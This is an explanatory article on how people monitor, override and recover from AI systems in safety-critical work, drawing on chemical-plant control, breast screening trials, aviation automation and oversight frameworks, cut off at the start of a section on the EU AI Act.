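# Human oversight, intervention and recovery in AI-supported safety-critical operations

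## What oversight, intervention and recovery mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. It matters most in safety-critical operations, where a mistake can injure or kill people. These include flying aircraft, treating patients, and process control, which is the running of chemical plants, refineries and power stations. AI systems now do part of this work, such as marking suspect regions on medical scans and adjusting valves. Pilots, clinicians and plant operators still have to notice when these systems go wrong and correct the problem.

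Human operators have three jobs. From hour to hour, oversight is mostly monitoring, which means watching the system, its outputs and its surroundings for signs that something is wrong. Intervention means correcting, overriding, stopping or taking over from the AI system. Recovery means bringing the operation to a safe condition after a failure, and then back to normal service.

Intervention is part of oversight but has its own requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity for reducing risk. It says that to be able to intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. An operator who spots a fault but needs a manager's approval to shut the unit down meets only the first condition.

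### One event in a chemical plant

Suppose an AI controller runs a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a plant separates liquids by their boiling points. In a joint announcement with the chemical company ENEOS Materials, the Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa (2023) reported that its software had controlled a distillation column for almost a year in a field test, and that ENEOS Materials would officially adopt it. The software uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and reward. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the software as an everyday part of operations at the plant. The companies are describing their own project, but their accounts establish that the setting is realistic. The failure described next is imaginary.

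The controller holds the temperature near the bottom of the column at a target by adjusting the steam that heats it. One night the temperature sensor starts to read low, by a little more every few minutes, and the controller adds steam to bring each low reading back up. The temperature on the screen stays exactly on target while the real temperature climbs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes it causes, hiding the trend until it is beyond control.

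The operator therefore has to notice a problem that the temperature display hides. She sees that the steam valve is further open than normal for this feed rate, and that the pressure has risen although the displayed temperature has not. Because these readings don't fit together, she intervenes by switching off the controller and partly closing the steam valve by hand.

Now she needs to bring the column to a safe state, a condition in which the operation can remain without causing harm while people deal with the problem. She stops the feed and lets all the condensed vapour run back down inside, so that no product leaves. The column can stay like this for a good while. Reaching a safe state is the first half of recovery. The second half takes longer and involves more people. A technician finds and replaces the sensor, someone tests the product that the column made while it was too hot, and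 someone decides whether the AI controller is fit to run the column again. The operator brings the feed up by hand before she returns control to the AI controller. If the controller has to stay off for a week, the plant depends on its fallback, which means the people, procedures and equipment that do the work when the AI system cannot.

Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on how difficult and expensive it is to stop the process, and on how fast the failure develops. Operators can pause a process column, for example, but not an aircraft in flight. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the plant should do it automatically. Otherwise, a person or an automatic system has to stabilise the process while it keeps running. If a failure unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers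 cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

Medicine also differs because a person can intervene without taking manual control. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool overrules one output for one patient. Recovery may mean going back to find the patients whose bleeding the tool had already missed.

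### The person as supervisor

Engineers call the operator's position supervisory control, by analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a 1983 workshop on the subject.

In the strict sense of the term, the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer closes the control loop by measuring, acting and measuring again without waiting for anyone. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that processes data for display, or one that turns a person's command into detailed actions without checking the result. The column controller fits the strict sense, while the scan-reading tool fits the broader one at most.

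Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps. The operator on the column would plan by working out what purity the customer wants, instruct the computer by entering a target, monitor the result and adjust the target as needed, intervene if necessary, and learn something for the next plan. They count adjusting a target as part of monitoring and use "intervening" to mean breaking into the automatic loop. Monitoring and adjusting repeat constantly, while lessons reach the planning stage only after long delays. Sheridan's *Automation* lists a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Real events need not follow that order. The operator on the column took over when she knew only that two readings disagreed, and the diagnosis came hours later.

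No supervisor can follow everything that happens in a complex system, so supervision depends heavily on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that how trustworthy the operator perceives the system to be determines the operator's behaviour, even if that perception is wrong. An operator who trusts the system too little spends the shift checking low-level functions, and past some point would do better to run the process alone.

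The workshop favoured keeping a person there because it judged people far better than any computer of the time at finding the best course in non-routine circumstances. One reason was that nobody could write down the goals and equations for such circumstances. Learned AI weakens that reason, because a controller that learns from experience does not need an engineer to supply the equations. But it does need experience of the circumstances, and rare emergencies provide very little.

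### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long, and it explains why the operator on the column may be badly prepared for her night.

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can specify. Operators are left with the remaining work, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that mostly involves monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

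By the time an operator needs to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so ordinary actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Automation has removed the practice that operators need to maintain their skills. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Knowing how far to turn a control, and when, fades without use, so years of monitoring can turn an expert back into a beginner. If the process then responds oddly in an emergency, the operator may not know whether the plant is faulty or their last action was wrong. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators develop an understanding of how a process behaves only by applying it and seeing the results,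 so they cannot gain it from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and this knowledge quickly goes out of date. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, so if she must act quickly, she does so with very little information.

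Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated plant is difficult. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore install alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the operator must check a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than a person, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot check the decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to approve them.

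She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that this problem was hidden in the plants of her day because the people monitoring them were former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would never have the chance to acquire.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's experiments and on plant practice, and she acknowledged its limits. It has little force where the plant can simply shut itself down, and it is weaker where alarms go off throughout the day, because operators then get plenty of experience. The argument also assumes that skill fades, which is an empirical question. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite evidence of weaker unaided performance under routine automation in colonoscopy and aviation, but note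 that none of it isolates the cause.

### What learned AI changes

A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as how far to open the steam valve when the temperature is a given number of degrees below target. A learned controller follows a pattern that a training process extracted from data or trial runs. Nobody wrote the pattern down, and it is hard to work out afterwards. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that Bainbridge's warnings about automation still hold and that AI calls for new ones.

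It is also harder to know where a learned system can be relied on. Engineers call the conditions for which they have designed and tested a system its operating domain. For a simple control loop, they can often state it as a range of temperatures and flows. For a learned system, the limits depend on which combinations of conditions were in the training data. According to *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, AI performs worse in situations unlike its training, and even the developers may not know where the weaknesses are. Users are even less likely to know, because they had no part in the training.

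Errors also tend to come without warning, because a learned model's output for an unfamiliar input can look as confident as any other. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley gives the example of chatbots, which mix invented facts into otherwise sound answers and so make it hard for people to judge how far to trust them. HFES wants AI systems to show users how reliable their sensors are and how confident the system is in its assessment. On the column, a display that flagged the conflict between temperature and pressure would have spared the operator most of her investigation.

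Performance can also drift. Conditions may change while the model stays the same, as when a plant buys a different raw material or a hospital replaces its scanner. The supplier may also change the model. HFES warns that software updates can alter an AI system's behaviour dramatically, leaving the operator with an out-of-date idea of what it will do. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published for plant owners, lists process models that drift over time among the significant risks.

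*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises the most general worry. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, usually with a language model choosing them. The paper argues that because developers build agents to be flexible, nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand, and thorough testing costs more than most organisations can afford. This applies less to a controller that can only move the valves on one column, because it has few possible actions, even if it might meet many different conditions.

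The difference between a conventional and a learned controller matters less to the person in charge at the moment of failure than in the minutes afterwards. A conventional controller with the same bad sensor would have opened the same valve. The Norwegian interview with Endsley also covers the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a conventional automatic system pushed the nose down in error and pilots lacked adequate training in switching it off. Two crashes killed 346 people. After a failure, an operator can reason backwards from an open valve to a low reading if the controller follows a written rule, but she may be unable to do so if a learned controller weighed dozens of measurements at once. This complaint is old. Bainbridge wanted computers to decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator could follow, even if that made them less efficient.

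### Three ways the person can fail

Suppose the column overheats and the operator does not stop it in time. Gan and Gan distinguish three failures that an accident report might all label "operator error".

Her skill and judgement were intact, but another unit had kept her busy, so she may have lacked situation awareness, an up-to-date picture of the process in the column. Lack of situation awareness is a large part of the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of understanding and controlling a process that automation has been running.

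Or she may have seen the pressure rise but believed the controller's report that operation was normal. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency, even among experts, to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag.

Or she may have lost the skill of controlling the column by hand. In that case, she knew the column was too hot, distrusted the display and took over promptly, but then made the column unstable because she had not controlled one manually for three years. This is called skill decay. A younger colleague would have done no better that night if he had never learned manual control, because AI had done the work that should have taught him.

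The remedies cannot replace one another. A good briefing updates an expert who has lost track of events, but it does not help someone who lacks the skill to control the column. Simulator practice restores skill in operating the valve, but the operator still needs information about the plant's current state. Neither remedy guarantees that a person will overrule a usually reliable machine when it is wrong.

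In practice the failures overlap. Mitchell and colleagues gather research on all of them under the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer", and it is plausible that an operator whose skill has faded will also defer more readily. But their paper is a position paper, and evidence for one failure does not establish another. An experiment in which doctors accept a wrong suggestion shows that they deferred to it on that occasion. Finding out whether they could have handled the case alone requires a test with the AI system switched off.

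## Which safety functions people keep

The ways the operator on the distillation column can fail depend on which tasks the plant's designers left to her. Engineers call this choice function allocation, which means deciding whether a person, a machine or both will do each task that keeps an operation safe.

### Fitts's list

The best-known method is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts on how air traffic control might divide its work between people and machines. Fitts and his colleagues credited people with detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They credited machines with responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely,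 doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever does it better.

Some entries are out of date. Software now finds patterns in X-ray images, and the AI controller at ENEOS Materials sets valves that used to depend on operators' judgement. But correcting the entries would not answer the main objection, which is that the list treats tasks as separable. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains and creates new work. (The first half of their title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at".)

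Operators of the ENEOS Materials column, for example, used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, and each adjustment gave them a reason to look at the level in the column. When a controller takes over the valves, the operators are meant to give up only the adjusting, but they also lose the habit that kept them informed, unless someone makes monitoring a separate task.

### Four stages of a task

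*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the paper's ten-point scale for decisions, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

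They recommended judging a design first by its effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. By those tests, extensive automation suits gathering and analysing information better than making risky decisions. Consistent with this, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that people coped worse with a failure when the automation had been choosing the action than when it had only been analysing information.

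Dekker and Woods's objection still partly applies to the model, because the model divides a task into parts. But it also requires the designer to consider how each division will affect the person.

### One column, three ways of dividing the work

The ENEOS Materials column in Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Sensors collected most of the information, while the operators did much of the analysis, made the decision and set the valves.

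Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk in which Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, described how operators handed valve control to an AI in stages. Engineers first trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data and checked its behaviour. Then, for six months, the AI proposed valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. In terms of the four-stage model, the computer suggested decisions, and people approved them and carried them out. After those six months, the company let the AI set the valves directly, which automated both decision and action.

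The first long run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the controller, announced that "basically, no human intervention was required" and that operators only had to monitor. But in Yokogawa's later account of the project, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had a way to stop it but phoned first, which suggests that they could not tell a good move from a faulty one, and perhaps that they doubted their authority to act on a suspicion.

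Operators still monitored the column, could switch the AI off and return to conventional control, and had planned responses for an AI malfunction. People also decided what the AI should aim for. The staff described a model that works within 5% either side of the target level, and Sakura said fixed rules limited what the AI could do.

Sakura says the controller has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. All the published accounts come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. They do not report how often alarms or interlocks had to act, or whether anyone tested the operators with a deliberate fault. They are decent evidence that the arrangement can run for years, but they provide very little evidence that the people monitoring it would catch a bad valve movement. In Hydrocarbon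 Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president counts it as a benefit that after the change "the operator did not need to do anything", which Bainbridge would have considered the problem.

### Layers of protection

The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks active, so the company did not rely on operators alone to catch the AI's mistakes. An interlock blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds; for example, it might stop a pump when a tank is full. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Yokogawa says the plant's control system also works alongside emergency shutoff devices and fire protection.

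Process engineers call this arrangement layers of protection. The ordinary controller, whether learned or conventional, keeps the process near its target. If the controller fails, an alarm alerts the operator. If the operator does not fix the problem, a safety instrumented system shuts the equipment down. This system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Relief valves and containment come after that.

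Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplication. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a controller failure pushes a column towards dangerous pressure once in ten years, that the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and that the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

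or once in 10,000 years. The human layer reduces the risk tenfold and the shutdown system a hundredfold, so the plant can tolerate an operator who is only moderately reliable.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the imaginary accident on the distillation column, the temperature sensor drifted low. If the controller, the alarm and the shutdown system all use that sensor, a single fault disables all three, and the chance of an accident is roughly the chance of the sensor fault. Independence is worth checking again when a learned controller is installed, because it may use many more measurements than the old one, including some that the protective layers use. Sharing other equipment also makes the layers less independent. At Yokkaichi, some of the interlocks are part of the control system the AI uses to move the valves, so they give less independent protection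 than a shutdown system with its own sensors and logic would.

A shutdown system also covers only the dangers that engineers foresaw and could express as a limit, such as excessive pressure in a column. People still have to judge whether the product is fit to ship, whether a slow trend looks odd, and whether the plant is ready to restart.

### What AI does in service

Few airline pilots or air traffic controllers work with learned AI in their core tasks. The autopilots on today's airliners are conventional automation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that the industry is exploring AI assistance for aircrew and controllers. The agency expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Its classification of AI systems extends to advanced automation with little or no human intervention,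 but including that category doesn't mean such systems are in use.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) worked with companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic services. Their paper, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, gives a similar account of current practice. In air traffic control, the airspace is divided into sectors so that no controller has too many aircraft to handle. Supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors, and they gather the information from several platforms because they have no integrated system to help them. Mussi and colleagues propose an AI system that would predict when a change is needed and either recommend it or carry it out.

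Power grids are at much the same stage. When a line is close to overload, engineers think of possible remedies, such as switching connections or asking a power station to produce less, and test them in a simulator. They have few automated assistants to suggest remedies. The proposed AI assistant would recommend actions and learn from the engineers' responses. If nobody acts in time, protective equipment disconnects the overloaded line automatically. That protects the line but pushes its power onto neighbouring lines, which can make problems there worse.

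Nuclear operators have been even more cautious. At Diablo Canyon in California, the power company PG&E has installed a generative AI tool that searches plant documents. The tool is not connected to the reactor's controls, and people still run the reactor. A separate protection system automatically inserts the control rods when a measurement crosses a limit.

Medicine has gone further, and AI now helps to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in places including Hungary, some American clinics and the screening programme of the Danish Capital Region, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that checks clinicians' notes at a chain of clinics in Nairobi and warns of possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians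 with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. They still examined the patient and could ignore the warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software flags something in an image and researchers have run randomised trials.

People hand over the most in automated insulin delivery, because the machine acts on the patient's body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every few minutes an algorithm adjusts the pump's background dose. Most of these algorithms use conventional control calculations rather than learned models. With most systems, the user still announces meals, eats something when blood sugar falls too low, replaces the sensor and tubing, and checks doubtful readings with a finger-prick test. The pump caps the dose, and it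 returns to a preset rate if the sensor signal stops. But if the sensor reads too high, the pump may give too much insulin, and the low-glucose alarm may not sound because it relies on the same sensor. The finger-prick test is the independent check, but it depends on the patient suspecting that the reading is wrong.

| Function | Status of the AI | AI's part | Human part | Independent technical backup |
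|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading screening mammograms | In service in some programmes | Scores scans and marks suspicious areas; in some programmes, sets the number of readers | Read the scans and decide whom to recall | None that would reveal a missed cancer |
| Diagnosis in primary care | In service at some clinics | Warns of possible mistakes | Examine the patient, diagnose and treat | None |
| Insulin dosing | In service, mostly with conventional algorithms | Measures glucose and adjusts the background dose | Announce meals, treat low blood sugar, check doubtful readings | Dose limits on the pump; weak protection against a wrong sensor reading |
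| Setting valves on a distillation column | In service at Yokkaichi | Sets two valves | Monitor, stop the AI, return to conventional control | Interlocks and emergency shutoff devices |
| Running a nuclear reactor | In service for document search only | Finds documents | Operate the reactor | Reactor protection system |
| Flying an airliner | Under exploration | Would assist the crew | Fly, or supervise conventional automation | Conventional terrain and collision warnings |
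| Dividing airspace into sectors | Proposed | Would predict when to split or merge sectors | Decide on every change | Collision-avoidance equipment on board aircraft |
| Relieving overloaded power lines | Proposed | Would recommend remedies | Devise remedies and test them by simulation | Automatic disconnection of the line |

The last column matters most for judging whether a lesson from one industry applies to another. A chemical plant can let an AI system move valves partly because a separate machine will stop the process if the operator misses a dangerous fault. A missed tumour does not push any measurement past a limit, so hospitals can rarely build an equivalent and instead rely on a second person to catch the mistake.

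### MASAI: AI decides how many people look

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which scans need the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effects on detection and workload.

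Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the scan. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

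| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding more cancers is not a benefit in itself, because some tumours found at screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They include the cancers that screening missed.

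Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published that result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI against 93 without. The counts are correct, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial's firmer finding is that screening with AI detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, without more false alarms among healthy women.

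At least one radiologist read every scan, and radiologists made every decision to recall. They could also take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. They recalled only 38.9% of the scans in the highest-risk group, although they were supposed to recall these unless the alarm was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it matters that radiologists have the final say, and the recall rate supports this for false alarms.

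The trial provides less evidence about the opposite mistake, when the software gives a low score to a scan with a visible cancer. Only one radiologist reads such a scan, and that radiologist knows the score is low. The researchers showed the score deliberately, hoping to create a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists slower to suspect cancer in low-risk scans and quicker to suspect it in high-risk ones. This relies on the same tendency that underlies automation bias. The interval cancer results suggest that it helps on average, but it also makes the human check weakest when the software has missed a cancer.

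*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. A high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. Because the AI added a check without replacing any, its errors were less dangerous, but it could not save radiologists any reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, in the same study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

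MASAI also used ordinary double reading as a fallback for the 342 scans that the software failed to process. This is easy for under 1% of scans, but if the software were down for a month, radiologists would have to do about 80% more readings than usual. A clinic that had used the savings to hire fewer radiologists could not manage that. The fallback would also need people who can read well without an AI score. Fourteen of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, and they had learned the work before AI arrived. Many Swedish regions are now adopting the method, so later radiologists will have to read as independently without the same training.

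### When a person is too slow

Mussi and colleagues describe how grid operators calculate the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and a power station needs eight minutes to reduce its output, the engineer has two minutes to decide. When the time left is too short for a person to decide, Bainbridge's rule for fast failures applies, and the function should be automated.

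The clearest example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to field on the F-16 fighter in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft would hit the ground without an immediate recovery, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. The system uses conventional calculation rather than learned AI.

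Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which does not help one who has lost consciousness. Fighter pilots sometimes black out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. In 2016 this happened to a student pilot over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than sound. His instructor radioed him to recover. The automatic system pulled the aircraft out, and the student survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

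The designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding the collision third. The system therefore acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. When it does act, it automates all four stages of the four-stage model for a few seconds.

Civil pilots' organisations propose a different division of functions between people and AI. In their December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) demand that AI only present options, together with its confidence in each and the reasons for selecting them. The pilot must choose one of the options or reject them all, and must initiate any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that acts on an AI system's output.

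The pilots' organisations give two main reasons. First, people can improvise in situations that nobody foresaw, whereas an AI system outside its operating domain may stop responding or invent an answer with no sign that it has done so. Second, if pilot and machine share a decision, it becomes unclear who is liable, which might tempt pilots to do what protects them legally instead of what is safest. Because these organisations represent pilots, they have an interest in the answer, and the paper contains no measurements. But the Boeing 737 MAX accidents support at least the demand for an override that crews know how to use.

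A month before the joint paper, IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) set out rules for any system that can move an aircraft's controls or change its thrust. Pilots should select the level of automation and be able to take over without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, and manufacturers should add new systems only to solve proven safety problems. An automatic recovery system that keeps the aircraft from flying into the ground could meet those conditions if pilots could override it. If it used learned AI, however, it would break the joint paper's rule that the pilot must initiate every action. An unconscious pilot cannot initiate anything, so applying the rule here would lead to deaths. The rule is much more reasonable for choices such as where to divert with a sick passenger, when the crew has minutes to compare options and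 may have information that the software lacks.

The case for automatic recovery is also weaker on an airliner than on a fighter. An airliner has a second pilot who can usually take over if the first collapses, which is one reason proposals for smaller crews are contentious. A fighter's automatic system can wait until the last moment because the aircraft can turn so sharply. On an airliner, the system would have to act sooner, while a competent crew might still be dealing with the problem, so it would more often take control from pilots who were right. Airliners' terrain warning systems warn the crew to pull up but generally leave them to fly the manoeuvre.

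## How regulators and frameworks define the oversight role

The pilots' organisations want a person to decide and initiate every action. An airline that accepts that rule still has to work out what the pilot must be able to see, and who will act when she keeps reporting the same fault. Researchers and regulators have tried to settle such questions by treating oversight as a job with its own duties, information and authority.

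### Oversight as an assigned job

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It divides work into two layers. The task layer is the job the AI system helps with, including the people who do it and the rules they follow. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch that work and can change it, along with their own tools and organisation. For example, when AI marks possible bleeding on head scans, the radiologist reading a scan works in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the readings works in the oversight layer.

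One person can hold roles in both layers. The first radiologist uses the tool, and also oversees it whenever she overrules an output or reports a pattern of errors. A hospital might therefore assume that its radiologists are overseeing the tool without having told them to or given them time for it. Gaube and colleagues insist on explicit assignment for this reason, but even that may not be enough. They worked through a hypothetical hiring system in which two people were formally responsible for oversight, and found a risk that each would leave it to the other.

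They divide oversight further by what people examine and what they can change. In real-time oversight, people act on single outputs before they cause harm, such as when the operator switches off the controller on the distillation column. In systemic oversight, people study many outputs over days or weeks, and can retrain the model or reorganise the work around it. An engineer might notice that the controller has used slightly more steam each month, which no operator would see in one shift. Compliance oversight means checking that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties, and forcing a change if it does not.

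At each of these levels, the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. This cycle resembles the supervisor's cycle that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, except that an overseer can also intervene by handing the problem to someone else. For example, a radiologist who cannot retrain a model can report its errors to people who can.

Gaube and colleagues then list the conditions for the cycle to work. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer needs the authority, skill, willingness and awareness to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. At Yokkaichi, stopping the AI was feasible, but the operators who phoned first may have lacked a clear interpretation of the information or the authority to act on it.

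This part of the framework builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sarah Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the system and the situation.
- **Self-control:** she is in a fit state to decide and to carry out her decision.
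- **Fitting intentions:** she actually wants to reduce the risk.

The last two conditions are easy to forget because a better display cannot provide them. A controller who is exhausted after a night shift may have all the information and authority she needs and still not meet the third condition. A productivity target that rewards quick acceptance of AI outputs makes the fourth harder to meet.

All four conditions describe the overseer at a single point in time. A person may meet them all in her first year with an AI system, but by her fifth year she may have forgotten how the process behaves and no longer meet the second condition.

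### The template filled in for air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and tried it on four cases. One is an air traffic control room where AI predicts aircraft paths, warns of conflicts and recommends ways to resolve them. Most control rooms currently use less AI than this. The table summarises their answers.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
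|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | Controllers and their supervisors | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, AI developers | Compliance officers, auditors, safety assurance staff |
| What they monitor | Alerts and predicted paths, compared with radar, flight records and weather | Error patterns, incident reports, logs of rejected recommendations | Audits, incident reports, gaps in the evidence |
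| How often | Continuously | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Periodically, and after incidents or system changes |
| What they can do | Override or modify a recommendation, switch off a function, call for technical help | Retrain or redesign the system, switch to a backup | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system or a person |

Suppose the AI predicts that two aircraft will pass too close together and recommends turning one of them left. The controller knows there is a storm on that side, so she turns the other aircraft instead. Her decision resolves the conflict between those two flights, and the system logs it. Engineers can learn little from one rejected recommendation, but if controllers in several sectors keep rejecting turns towards bad weather, engineers can use the logged wind estimates and route calculations to find the cause and change the model. In most organisations,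 according to Gaube and colleagues, a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before it goes into service.

The template works well for finding gaps like this, where one group has the information and another has the power to use it. Applying it in this case also showed that real-time oversight could fail if controllers and supervisors are unclear about who is responsible for what, or if controllers are too busy.

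It is weaker on controllers' skills. The entry for the AI system says that controllers no longer have to rely on working out flight paths in their heads. The fallback entry says that if the main systems become unusable, many organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. Controllers using that backup would presumably need to work out flight paths mentally. The entries describe controllers as highly trained and mention platforms for certifying people, but they include no test of controllers working without the AI. An organisation could therefore fill in every box without discovering that its fallback depends on a skill its staff no longer practise.

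### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires parts of the oversight role for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

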